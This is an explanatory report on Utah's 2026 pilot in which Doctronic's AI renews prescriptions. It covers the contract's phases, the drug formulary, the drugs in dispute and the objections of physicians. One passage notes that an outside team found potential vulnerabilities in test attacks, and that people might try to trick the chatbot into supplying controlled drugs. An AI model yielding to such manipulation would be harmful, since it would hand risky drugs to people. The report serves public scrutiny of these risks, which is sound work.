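Press reports have also disagreed about when Phase One ends. On 7 January 2026, the day after the state announced the programme, Axios cited a Politico report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's launch report said they would review the first 250 refills overall. Under the contract, Phase One covers 250 patients in total.

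The Office has since changed the rule. According to its published answers, the pilot would previously have advanced after 250 filled prescriptions in total, but each "medication group" now advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions of its own. The Office must still approve the move to Phase Two. It does not date the change. The January reports may reflect a plan the company already had at launch, before the Office put it into the agreement.

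Even the Office's account of the old rule differs from the contract, because it counts prescriptions where the contract counts patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people coming back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

The new rule improves on the old one. Under a single total, most of the first 250 cases could have been for blood-pressure tablets and statins, and the AI would then have been allowed to send orders for blood thinners even if physicians had reviewed very few of them. The Office does not define "medication group", but the contract's drug list has nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would have to approve 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all nine classes could move to the next stage.

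Some classes could take much longer than others. The class of anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs, which prevent blood clots, has only five drugs, while the cardiovascular class has dozens. So a patient who takes lisinopril and a blood thinner might have one renewal sent automatically and the other held for a physician on the same day. The Office has not said whether the Phase Two threshold of 1,000 patients also applies separately to each class.

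### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

No public source confirms that the Office extended Doctronic's agreement after October 2026, or that any group of drugs has entered Phase Two.

The last clear reports are from the summer, when physicians were still reviewing every order. The Associated Press reported, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 14 July, that the company expected to move soon to "fully automated refills". That phrase is imprecise, because the next step under the contract would automate the sending of orders, but physicians would still review all of them afterwards. About seven months into the pilot, Pavelle also told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". The pilot may have stayed in Phase One for so long because too few patients had used it, or because the Office was not ready to approve the change.

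Doctronic's description from the same month doesn't match. On its programme page, updated on 23 July, Doctronic told patients that a human physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". This is true of the later phases that the agreement allows, but a patient who read it that week would have misunderstood how the service then worked.

To continue past the first term, Doctronic had to request an extension by about 24 September, and the Office had to decide before the term ended a month later. The Office's published answers probably date from around 5 October, because they cover the acne pilot that Utah announced that day. In them, the Office still calls any continuation "a decision this office has to make". By then, it had rewritten the conditions for Phase Two and included Doctronic in its guidance on current pilots. This suggests that officials expected the pilot to continue,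 but does not show that they signed an extension.

If they did not, the AI lost its permission to authorise renewals in late October. The website could have stayed open anyway, because Doctronic's physicians can still prescribe under ordinary telehealth law, so a working service would not prove that the agreement is still in force. The Office's annual report to the Legislature, which is public and due before 30 November, has to cover the agreements in place and should show whether this one is among them.

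## Which drugs the system may renew

Doctronic's AI may renew only drugs on the formulary, the list in Schedule C of the contract. State officials and the company usually put the total at about 190 drugs, while Fierce Healthcare reported 191. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's copy of the contract has 192 numbered entries. Doctronic's version for patients, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, has 190. It omits a lidocaine patch and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate sedative that can cause dependence, and Doctronic does not explain why.

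Each entry lists a drug or a fixed combination of drugs, one or two conditions it treats, and a class. No entry gives a dose, and few specify whether the drug is a tablet, a cream or an inhaler. Hydrocortisone, for example, could be a cream for a rash or tablets that someone with failing adrenal glands needs to stay alive.

| Class in Schedule C | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Ibuprofen; cetirizine for allergies; albuterol inhalers for asthma; steroids such as prednisone |
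| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril and amlodipine for blood pressure; atorvastatin for cholesterol |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole for acid reflux; laxatives; iron; vitamin D |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | Antidepressants such as sertraline; donepezil for dementia |
| Women's health | 15 | Contraceptive pills, patch and ring; estradiol for menopause |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin for diabetes; levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid |
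| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost for glaucoma |
| Men's health | 7 | Tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate; sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor, aspirin |

Michelle Mello, a health law professor who is also on Utah's advisory group for AI in healthcare, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs in the pilot are low risk. That is fair for the list as a whole. Anyone can buy ibuprofen, cetirizine, melatonin or vitamin E without a prescription, and a renewal for one of them may matter mainly for insurance. The dispute is about a small number of drugs on the list.

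The classes may also affect how soon the AI works with less supervision. If these classes are the "medication groups" that now move separately to lighter review, 250 renewals of allergy tablets and inhalers could move prednisone into Phase Two. Doctronic's list for patients has 14 narrower categories, though prednisone and ibuprofen are still in the same one.

### What the list leaves out

Doctronic's proposal names only controlled substances as excluded, but the AI may not renew any drug that isn't listed in Schedule C.

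Controlled substances are excluded because people misuse and resell them and could try to trick a chatbot into supplying them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an outside team found potential vulnerabilities in test attacks on the system, but hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation. Doctronic also excludes medicines for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the most common of which are stimulants and therefore already controlled substances.

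Schedule C includes at least ten painkillers, among them naproxen and celecoxib, but no opioids. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) described the exclusions too broadly when they reported that the pilot excludes drugs for pain management. Semafor was more accurate in describing the excluded pain drugs as "commonly abused".

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company took all injectables off the list "for safety's sake". Injections carry extra risks, and too much insulin can kill within hours. But Pavelle hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, which include popular weight-loss injections, once the system has proved safe. Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to much wider use.

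The ban on injectables also seems to conflict with an entry in Schedule C, which lists medroxyprogesterone for contraception. Doctronic's patient list gives the drug's brand names as Provera, a tablet, and Depo-Provera, an injection. The injection is the form that women in the United States use as a contraceptive. The conflict is probably a drafting slip, but it means that the software can't determine from the drug's name alone whether a request is eligible.

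Doctronic also excludes short courses of antibiotics, which it groups with higher-risk medicines. It doesn't give a specific reason, but a patient who wants a second course may have an infection that the first didn't cure and that needs a new diagnosis.

That reasoning applies equally to some drugs on the list. Ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller, can cause severe bleeding and kidney damage. Its US label limits treatment to five days, but the shortest renewal the AI can issue is 30 days. The Office describes the list as "commonly prescribed maintenance medications", which ketorolac tablets plainly are not. The system's clinical guidelines should make it refuse such a request, but there is no good reason to have the tablets on the list.

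Even for a drug on the list, the AI may not write a first prescription or change the dose. Both require a new judgement about the patient's diagnosis or treatment, while a renewal extends a decision a clinician has already made.

### Who reviewed the list

According to Doctronic, its clinical team drew up the list, independent pharmacists reviewed it, and the state approved it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds in its May 2026 memorandum that several Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists evaluated the list in coordination with the Division. They recommended removing several drugs with elevated risk, and Doctronic removed them before launch. The Office did not name the reviewers or the drugs.

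The state's pharmacy regulators seem to have had little part in this. The Utah State Board of Pharmacy's *Agenda* (2026) for 24 February, about two months after the service went live, lists Doctronic as a discussion item. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that the Division, which oversees the boards of medicine and pharmacy, knew about the project but "didn't seem to have much involvement" in structuring it.

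Members of both boards later publicly criticised particular drugs. In response, the Office proposed removing one drug and restricting several others, all of which had passed the review before launch. The reviewers may have expected physicians to catch any problems during Phase One, but their reasoning isn't public.

### Drugs that need laboratory tests

The Office also wrote in its memorandum that the list excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". Medical Economics had reported the same in January. The Office relied on this claim when it recommended against requiring patients to share fuller medical records.

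Schedule C does not include warfarin, lithium, methotrexate, digoxin or amiodarone, which doctors manage with regular blood tests, but it does include other drugs that need monitoring.

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that an underactive thyroid no longer makes. Its US label calls for a blood test six to eight weeks after any dose change, and every 6 to 12 months once the dose is stable. Too much of the drug can cause an irregular heartbeat and bone loss, and too little lets the original illness return.

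Spironolactone, which treats heart failure and high blood pressure, makes the body retain potassium. According to the label, doctors should check a patient's potassium within a week of starting the drug or changing the dose, and regularly after that. High potassium can stop the heart, often without earlier symptoms. The danger is greater for patients who also take lisinopril or losartan, which are both on the list.

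Hydroxychloroquine, which treats lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, can permanently damage the retina. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends an eye examination within the first year of use and yearly screening after five years, or sooner for patients at higher risk. An eye examination is not a laboratory test, so the drug's inclusion doesn't strictly contradict the Office's claim. But Doctronic's interview has to cover only laboratory tests, so it could miss an overdue eye examination.

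Levothyroxine and spironolactone contradict the claim, and so do other parts of the same memorandum. The Office notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposes laboratory tests for three blood thinners and a diuretic. Doctronic's interview includes a question about "surveillance laboratory tests", which implies that some drugs on the list need them.

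A patient usually needs a renewal after about a year, when the refills run out and any yearly test, such as a thyroid test, is also due. In an ordinary practice, the renewal request often prompts the doctor to order the test. This timing matters even if officials meant "frequent" by "routine" and didn't count a yearly test. The Office could accurately say that the list leaves out many of the drugs that need the closest laboratory supervision, but this is a weaker argument for doing without a patient's test results.

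Some important checks don't involve a laboratory. Nau pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while Doctronic's system cannot. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on Drug Topics' advisory board, objected to AI renewals of psychiatric drugs because sudden events in a patient's life may call for a change in treatment. Schedule C includes 11 antidepressants, and the Office proposed no special rules for them. But stopping an antidepressant abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, so delaying a renewal also has risks.

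### The disputed drugs

The Office grouped the boards' concerns into three areas: drugs for irregular heartbeats, blood thinners, and the combination of steroids and diuretics.

Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats by slowing the electrical signals that pass through heart muscle. In a heart scarred by a heart attack, this slowing can set off a new and more dangerous rhythm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, heart-attack survivors died more often on flecainide or a related drug than on a placebo. A patient may therefore take flecainide safely for years until they develop heart disease. If no doctor has diagnosed the disease, the patient can't tell the chatbot about it.

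Apixaban and rivaroxaban block a protein that blood needs to clot, and clopidogrel stops blood cells called platelets from sticking together. These drugs prevent dangerous clots, including those that cause strokes, but make any bleeding harder to stop. In an Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July, Alan Smith, the Medical Board's chair, said blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding. Poor kidney function can raise the amount of apixaban or rivaroxaban in the blood. Aspirin and ibuprofen further increase the risk of bleeding.

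Prednisone and methylprednisolone are steroids that reduce inflammation. Doctors often prescribe them as a taper, a short course in which the dose falls every few days. If the system mistook a finished taper for long-term treatment, it could supply at least a month of a drug the patient no longer needed. Long-term steroid use raises blood sugar, thins the bones and can stop the adrenal glands from making cortisol. Stopping the drug suddenly can then make the patient seriously ill.

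Chlorthalidone lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys remove more salt and water, but the body also loses potassium. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and low sodium can cause confusion and falls, especially in older people. A blood test detects both.

The Office developed these proposals with clinical experts:

| Drug | Screening and limits | Tests | Physician visits |
|---|---|---|---|
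| Flecainide | Remove from the list | None | None |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Screening questions before every renewal, with any "yes" going to a physician; first supply of 30 days | Current laboratory results on file before release; kidney function reassessed at the first visit | About day 90, then twice a year |
| Prednisone, methylprednisolone | No automatic renewal of a short taper | For long-term prednisone, evaluation of blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function | For long-term prednisone, day 60, then every three months |
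| Chlorthalidone | None | Basic metabolic panel (a blood test of salts, sugar and kidney function) within 30 days of the first renewal; salts checked again at the visit | Day 90 |

For the blood thinners, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, and small injuries that keep bleeding. It would also ask about signs of bleeding in the brain, recently started aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. At the first visit, the physician would reassess whether the patient still needs the drug.

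These precautions would make the service much less convenient for the patients they cover. Someone on apixaban would need recent laboratory results before the first renewal and an appointment about three months later. Delay is also dangerous, because a patient with an irregular heartbeat who runs out of apixaban is at greater risk of a stroke. The Office did not propose a temporary supply for patients whose results are missing. Those patients would have to rely on a physician or on the 30-day emergency refill that Utah pharmacists can already provide.

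Some of the wording is also unclear. The Office presumably counts the days from a patient's first renewal with Doctronic, but doesn't say so. A blood test "within 30 days of the first refill" could be from the month before that renewal or the month after. Only a test before the renewal could stop the AI from renewing chlorthalidone for somebody whose potassium is already low.

The proposals also leave out drugs with similar risks. Ticagrelor prevents clots much as clopidogrel does and can also cause serious bleeding, but the Office proposed no rule for it. Hydrochlorothiazide and furosemide can lower potassium, as chlorthalidone does, and they have no rule either. The Office seems to have worked mainly from the drugs that critics named, although the same reasoning called for checking the whole list.

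The Office went further with flecainide, proposing to remove "the antiarrhythmic class more broadly". Flecainide is the only drug that Schedule C lists for arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat). Pharmacologists also count beta-blockers such as metoprolol as antiarrhythmics, but the Office almost certainly did not mean to remove these, because they are common blood-pressure drugs.

### What the state has adopted

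The Office published these rules as proposals on 6 May 2026. It wanted them in the agreement and asked Doctronic to document that it had put the safeguards in place.

In undated slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah lists "One drug removed from formulary" among its improvements to the pilot, without naming the drug. The July story in The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several medicines had been removed in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, which is almost certainly flecainide. The numbers may differ because the story included drugs that Doctronic removed before launch. The company's list of drugs for patients still included flecainide in June, so either Doctronic removed it later or the page was out of date.

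The outcome of the other proposals is less clear. The slides also include "Clarification of process on certain drugs", which could cover the screening questions, laboratory tests and physician visits, or only some of them. In Phase One, the reviewing physician can ask for a missing test before approving a renewal. In Phase Two, a pharmacist could dispense a blood thinner before any physician has read the patient's answers, so a missing test would stop the renewal only if Doctronic had built the system to require the test.

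## Why Utah's officials and Doctronic favour the pilot

Utah's officials and Doctronic stress the harm that patients can suffer when a renewal comes too late, while critics of the pilot worry mostly about harm from wrong renewals. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that a safety analysis has to weigh the added risks of a new way of renewing prescriptions against the harm that better access prevents.

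### The case in the supporters' own terms

The company and state officials have made the argument in several documents and interviews. It has five premises:

1. Many renewals follow a routine. Someone who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years usually needs the same tablet again, and a standard set of questions can show whether anything has changed.
2. Renewals are often slow, and patients who run out of medicine while they wait miss doses.
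3. Missed doses make people ill, send them to hospital and sometimes kill them.
4. Utah has too few physicians, especially in rural areas, and renewals take up time they could spend on patients who need more attention.
5. Only use with real patients can show whether AI can safely do this work, so the state should test it under supervision and for a limited time.

If these premises hold, a state that refuses to run the test also puts patients at risk.

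In a blog post quoted in Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), Doctronic wrote that renewing a blood-pressure prescription after two years without changes takes little clinical judgement but still needs somebody's review and approval. Mello, who advises Utah on AI, similarly notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. She adds that renewal requests by email create unpaid work for prescribers who already have too much administration, and concludes that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

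Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites a 2024 newspaper report that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. Rural counties typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents, and some have none. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to Medical Economics.

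Authorising a full year's supply at once is a simpler way to reduce part of the renewal burden. A practice that does this has to handle each stable prescription only once a year, with or without AI. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article to show how much time renewals consume, and according to the article's title, physicians can save two hours a day "with annual prescription refills".

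Doctronic's blog post cites an average wait of about 26 days for a physician's appointment in major US cities, and more than 45 days in some places, but those figures are for new patients. People who already have a doctor can often get a renewal by sending a message, as Doctronic's account of routine renewals implies. The long wait mainly affects patients who have no regular doctor, or whose doctor insists on a visit before renewing.

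Even those patients can book a video visit with a telehealth company, such as Doctronic, or ask a pharmacist for a 30-day emergency refill. The Office is therefore comparing the pilot with the slowest alternative when it claims that AI could cut a wait of weeks or months to minutes. The pilot's main advantages over a video visit are that it costs less and that, in the later phases, patients won't have to wait for a doctor to be free.

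### Where the figures come from

Supporters often say that non-adherence, patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed, each year causes about 125,000 American deaths and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. The Office takes these numbers from *Adherence and health care costs*, a 2014 review by Iuga and McGuire in the journal Risk Management and Healthcare Policy. Doctronic's proposal cites a 2017 article from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the cost. The estimates are old, and the top of the cost range is three times the bottom.

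The Office wrote that researchers have estimated non-adherence to be "associated with" these deaths, but Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that it causes "125,000 preventable deaths". The distinction matters because people who take their medicines reliably tend to be healthier in other ways. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of heart drugs, men who took a placebo reliably died about half as often over five years as men who took it irregularly. The placebo contained no active drug, so something else about the men must explain the difference. Missing doses of many drugs does harm, but a simple comparison of people who take their medicines with people who don't will exaggerate the harm.

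The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a second figure in the state's January news release, writing that renewals account for "roughly 80% of all medication activity". The office gave no source and didn't define "medication activity". If the figure counts every time a pharmacy supplies a drug that the patient already takes, it includes ordinary refills, which can outnumber renewals by three to one for someone who collects 90 days' supply at a time. Readers can't use the 80% figure to estimate how much work the AI could take over unless the state explains what it counted.

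The third figure is that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office takes it from the 2023 state data in the Primary Care Scorecard, published by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. The Office also gives two national estimates, 9.7% and about 25%. The lower one comes from a federal survey about whether adults have a usual place to go for medical care. Somebody who always uses the same clinic but sees a different doctor each time would count as having a usual place, so the surveys partly measure different things.

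The 22.1% is credible, but it probably overstates the share of likely users who have no doctor. KFF, the health research organisation behind the 25% estimate, found that nearly half of adults under 30 lacked a primary care doctor, but most people that young take no medicine for a chronic condition. The pilot also serves only patients who already have a prescription, so every user has seen a prescriber. The people who would benefit most have since lost touch with that prescriber, for example because they moved or the doctor retired, and none of the three estimates counts them.

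### How many missed doses come from late renewals

Even if the figure of 125,000 deaths were accurate, faster renewals could prevent only the deaths caused by late renewals. Neither Doctronic's proposal nor the Office's memorandum estimates how many there were.

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, without giving a source, that "about 30% of this problem" comes from friction in getting a prescription. His examples of friction included having no refills left and being unable to afford the medicine. The pilot addresses only the first of these, so even by his estimate, late renewals account for less than 30% of the problem.

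Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its proportional share of 125,000 deaths would be about 1,250 a year. If friction of every kind, including cost, accounts for 30% of those, a rough estimate is 375 deaths a year. The true number is probably lower because Utah has the youngest population of any state, and because the AI may not renew injectables such as insulin. Preventing even a few dozen deaths a year would be a good reason to run a pilot, but the national totals that supporters quote are several thousand times larger.

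The other causes of non-adherence differ in how far the AI could help. According to the CDC article that Doctronic cites, patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions. A system limited to renewals cannot change that. Other patients stop because the drug costs too much, they feel well and see no need for it, or they forget to take it. A new authorisation doesn't ensure that they take the drug.

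The pilot is more likely to help with side effects. Some patients stop taking a drug that makes them feel ill and never tell their doctor. Doctronic's chatbot asks about side effects, so a worrying answer could lead a physician to change the drug. This would help only patients who come back for a renewal, and many who have stopped taking a drug won't.

### Doctronic's business

Doctronic is a New York company that Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz launched in 2023. Its main product is a free chatbot that people can use anonymously to ask about their symptoms. The company earns money when users see a physician by video, for $39 or through their insurance. According to its proposal, by the time it signed the agreement with Utah, the chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats and the company had physicians in all 50 states, including more than 100 in Utah. Doctronic also supported its application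 with its own study of 500 urgent-care cases.

In January 2026, Doctronic charged $4 for each AI renewal. The company told Medical Economics that the fee covered the cost of verifying a patient's identity and retrieving medical records. That description seems to conflict with the contract, in which Doctronic promises to pay for identity checks itself and make them free for users, though the company could reply that the $4 is a price for the whole renewal. Doctronic's executives expect the price to fall, and insurance or a cheap annual membership might eventually cover it.

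Investors have funded Doctronic quickly. Health Tech World's *Doctronic raises US$40m Series B* (2026) lists $5 million from Union Square Ventures and a $20 million Series A in 2025, then a $40 million Series B in March 2026, for a total of $65 million. Abstract and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the latest round. In its press release, *Round co-led by Abstract and Lightspeed follows 15× growth* (2026), Doctronic reported more than 300,000 weekly users and said its annualised revenue had grown fifteenfold in under six months, to at least $10 million. Annualised revenue is a projection from recent sales, so Doctronic had not necessarily earned that much in a year. It does not seem to have published newer figures.

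Doctronic earns almost nothing from the pilot's fees. If each of the 1,250 patients in the contract's first two phases paid for one renewal, the company would collect $5,000, far less than the cost of the physicians who review the cases. The pilot may also bring in some customers for video visits, but neither they nor the fees are its main commercial value.

The pilot lets Doctronic claim to be first. The funding announcement describes it as "the first AI system legally authorized to practice medicine in the United States". That overstates a permission to renew listed drugs, especially while a physician still had to approve every order. Promotional mentions of the agreement need the Office's consent, but this claim of legal authorisation may not count as a mention because it doesn't name Utah.

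The pilot also gives Doctronic a record to show larger customers. Torys' *Doctronic raises US$40 million in Series B financing* (2026) reports that the money will fund partnerships with hospital systems, universities, other digital health companies and payers (mainly insurers), as well as an expansion into children's medicine. Pavelle told Health Tech World that payers see Doctronic as "unlimited primary care at a predictable cost". Insurers have little reason to believe this claim while physicians have to check everything the AI does, so evidence from Utah that physicians can safely check less would make the offer more convincing.

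Both founders openly want AI to do much more than renewals. In the proposal, Doctronic wrote that its AI could handle "a significant share of routine care", including managing chronic conditions. Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he envisions AI ordering tests and analysing the results, so that doctors could manage thousands more patients. If he is right, this could greatly help rural Utah. It would also be worth far more to Doctronic than $4 renewals, so the company has a strong interest in a favourable result from the pilot.

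### What the state wants to learn

State officials deny that money plays any part in their decisions. Members of the Medical Board had warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office replied that the state has "no interest in the financial outcomes of any company" and does not promote any. The claim that it does not promote companies is harder to accept, since the January release praised Doctronic as one of several "mission-driven companies" and ended with a flattering description of its product. Officials also have an institutional reason to want the pilot to succeed, because the Office's three objectives are fostering innovation, learning about AI and protecting the public.

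In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Zach Boyd, the Office's director, gives two reasons for choosing renewals: they are interesting "as a public health problem", and they are a way to use the healthcare workforce efficiently. He also worries that regulators move too slowly, and wants companies to proceed without "waiting years and years for the government to figure itself out". But he says the state takes no position on "whether people should like this business", according to an opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that supported the pilot because so little data exists on AI in real-world care.

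Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, presented the arrangement in the January release as a balance between innovation and consumer safety. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the sandbox, said the sandbox would help to "simplify costs and lower prescription drug prices". A renewal doesn't change what a pharmacy charges for a drug, so any saving would have to come from fewer paid appointments or fewer complications. Cullimore also cited the principle of "doctor, not device" and said that automation should support human judgement rather than replace it. That fits Phase One well but is difficult to reconcile with Phase Three, when no physician will look at most renewals.

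The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sees the main purpose of any pilot as finding out whether a rule needs updating and, if so, how. The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board list several "long-term regulatory hypotheses". In one, AI would work under a physician's oversight. In another, the state would treat AI more like a trainee doctor and monitor its "digital residency". The pilot could inform the choice among them even if it failed, provided the state learned why.

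### Evidence of benefit so far

The January release said that the pilot "is tracking" how promptly patients get their medicines, whether they take them, how satisfied they are, and the effects on safety, workload and cost. The contract's narrower benchmarks do not measure whether patients take their medicines, and they cover satisfaction and speed only in Phase Three. The Office can ask Doctronic for other data in the monthly reports, but the agreement does not require either side to find out whether patients miss fewer doses.

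In spring 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of benefits. It had only anecdotal feedback. People said that the service works in several languages and at any hour, that it responds immediately, and that the chatbot sometimes takes a fuller medical history. Some pharmacists found it convenient when a patient's prescription needed a new authorisation. These advantages are plausible, especially for someone who works nights or speaks little English, but the Office did not report how many people had described them.

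State officials and Doctronic have published more data since then, though almost all of it concerns safety. The five-month results that Fierce Healthcare reported describe how often the AI approved requests and how often physicians agreed with it. The slides for the Medical Board contain similar data and give no figures for waiting times, adherence or cost. Pavelle's remark that many patients return to renew a second or third drug suggests that they find the service easy to use, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have gone without the medicine.

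The design of the pilot explains part of the gap. While orders have to wait for a physician, the state cannot test whether the system can deliver renewals within minutes, as promised. The pilot also saves little physician time at this stage, because it mostly moves the review from the patient's own doctor to one at Doctronic. It can save substantial time only in Phase Three, once physicians stop reading every case.

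The January release also named fewer hospital visits and lower spending as aims, but these would be much harder to demonstrate. If 10% of patients like these go to hospital in a year and faster renewals reduced this to 9%, a study would need about 13,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under the original contract, the first two phases together cover 1,250 patients, and there is no comparison group.

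Gaps in treatment are easier to measure. Pharmacy records show when a patient's supply should have run out and when they collected the next one, so the Office could count the days in between. It would then need to compare Doctronic's users with similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way. That comparison could mislead, because people who seek out an online renewal may be unusually determined to stay on their medicine. The Office acknowledged this "unknown self-selection bias" in its memorandum. Randomly assigning volunteers to the AI service or their usual route would largely solve the problem, but the agreement does not provide for this.

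## Why the medical board and physicians' groups object

Physicians' groups objected as soon as Utah announced the pilot in January 2026, but they did not all fear the same error. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, worried about requests that only look routine. He told Fortune that even ordinary care takes "the ability to recognize when something isn't routine at all" (Nolan, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, 2026).

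Whyte also argued that a small error rate does harm when many people use a system. Doctronic's founders told reporters that their AI matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time and that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use it in the first year. In 20,000 renewals, the remaining 0.8% would come to 160 disagreements. The doctor would be wrong in some of those and many would be harmless, but someone would have to read the cases to find out which ones mattered.

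Physicians' groups also feared that people with substance use disorders would manipulate the chatbot to obtain drugs, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. Utah had already largely addressed this danger by excluding controlled substances from the pilot.

Robert Steinbrook, a physician at the consumer group Public Citizen, predicted in *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice* that clinicians would "ratify what the AI, or any other computer application, recommends". Researchers call this tendency automation bias. If Steinbrook is right, Phase One is less safe than it looks, because a physician who approves every order may not be exercising much judgement. Doctronic's reviewers did exercise some judgement, rejecting some of the renewals that the AI had approved and asking for more information on others. But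 they could still have missed cases that a doctor starting from scratch would have caught.

The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, was also among the early critics, according to Axios. In a letter of 25 June to the Medical Board's chair, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that a renewal request may be a chance to notice a worsening illness, a complication of the drug or an overdue check-up. The College also feared that the system could wrongly refuse renewals, since interrupting treatment can cause serious harm.

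Two law professors, Daniel Aaron and Christopher Robertson, raised a similar point in the medical journal JAMA. They wrote that with AI prescribing, patients might meet with clinicians less often, leaving fewer chances for a doctor to notice another problem or for a patient to mention one.

The pilot's measurements would not detect this kind of harm. Suppose a man renews his blood-pressure tablets through the chatbot and never mentions that he has become depressed, though he would have told his doctor during a visit. The renewal is correct, the reviewing physician agrees with it, and Doctronic counts it as a success. But the chatbot has caused harm only if he would otherwise have had that visit, and many practices renew such prescriptions without seeing the patient.

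Michelle McOmber, chief executive of the Utah Medical Association, called the pilot "completely inappropriate" in a MedPage Today article reposted by Awesome Capital as *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026). She feared that a renewed drug would interact with the patient's other medicines, that nothing guaranteed data security, and that the original prescriber would be liable for a renewal they had no part in. The contract's privacy terms and its provision for a named prescriber at Doctronic partly address her concerns about data and liability. Her concern about interactions is harder to dismiss, because the system can screen only for medicines it knows about.

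Pharmacists were less hostile. The National Community Pharmacists Association took a "wait and see" approach and asked Utah to examine whether the pilot leads to patients taking too many drugs at once or getting care from too many unconnected providers.

### The March meeting

The Medical Board's members complained to Zach Boyd, the director of the Office, at a meeting on 19 March. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) gives the fullest account of that meeting. Several members objected that Doctronic was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient, and called this essentially practising medicine without a licence. The Division had agreed not to enforce the licensing rule against Doctronic's AI, so the charge was out of date as a description of the law, though accurate as a complaint about what the state had allowed.

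Members also asked who would be liable if something went wrong, and some questioned particular drugs on the list. When asked whether individual physicians could opt out, Boyd said they could not, because the pilot was a "direct-to-consumer offering" and the choice belonged to the patient.

This matters to a doctor who authorises only six months of a drug in order to see the patient again before continuing it. With Doctronic, the patient can skip that appointment. Patients can already do so by booking a video visit with a different doctor, but that doctor has to make their own judgement before prescribing. In Phase Three, usually only the AI would make that judgement.

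"I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," said Alan Smith, the Board's chair.

### The letter of 20 April

A month later, in a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News dates the letter to March, perhaps through confusion with the meeting. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed it. The three members who did not were Spencer Pierson, a physician, and the Board's two public members, Grant Madsen and Rachel MacKay.

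The signatories supported the Legislature's instruction to explore AI in medicine and offered to help the Office find safe ways to use it. But they objected to this pilot on two grounds, one medical and one procedural.

The medical board and physicians' groups argue on clinical grounds that every renewal requires a reassessment because patients change. The board therefore concluded that renewals are "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners".

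Supporters of the pilot can accept the Board's other points, including that a renewal requires reassessment, without concluding that only a licensed person can do it. Doctronic's chatbot asks about the same things the Board wants checked. To support its conclusion, the Board would have to show that the chatbot reassesses patients badly, or worse than doctors do when they renew a prescription between appointments. The letter includes no evidence on either point and no example of a bad renewal.

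Smith later supplied part of the missing argument. At the Board's May meeting, he said the AI can only be as good as the information it receives, and patients leave things out of their medical history, sometimes deliberately. He also told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. A doctor who knows the patient is more likely to notice an omission, but a telehealth doctor who has never met them may have little more information than the AI.

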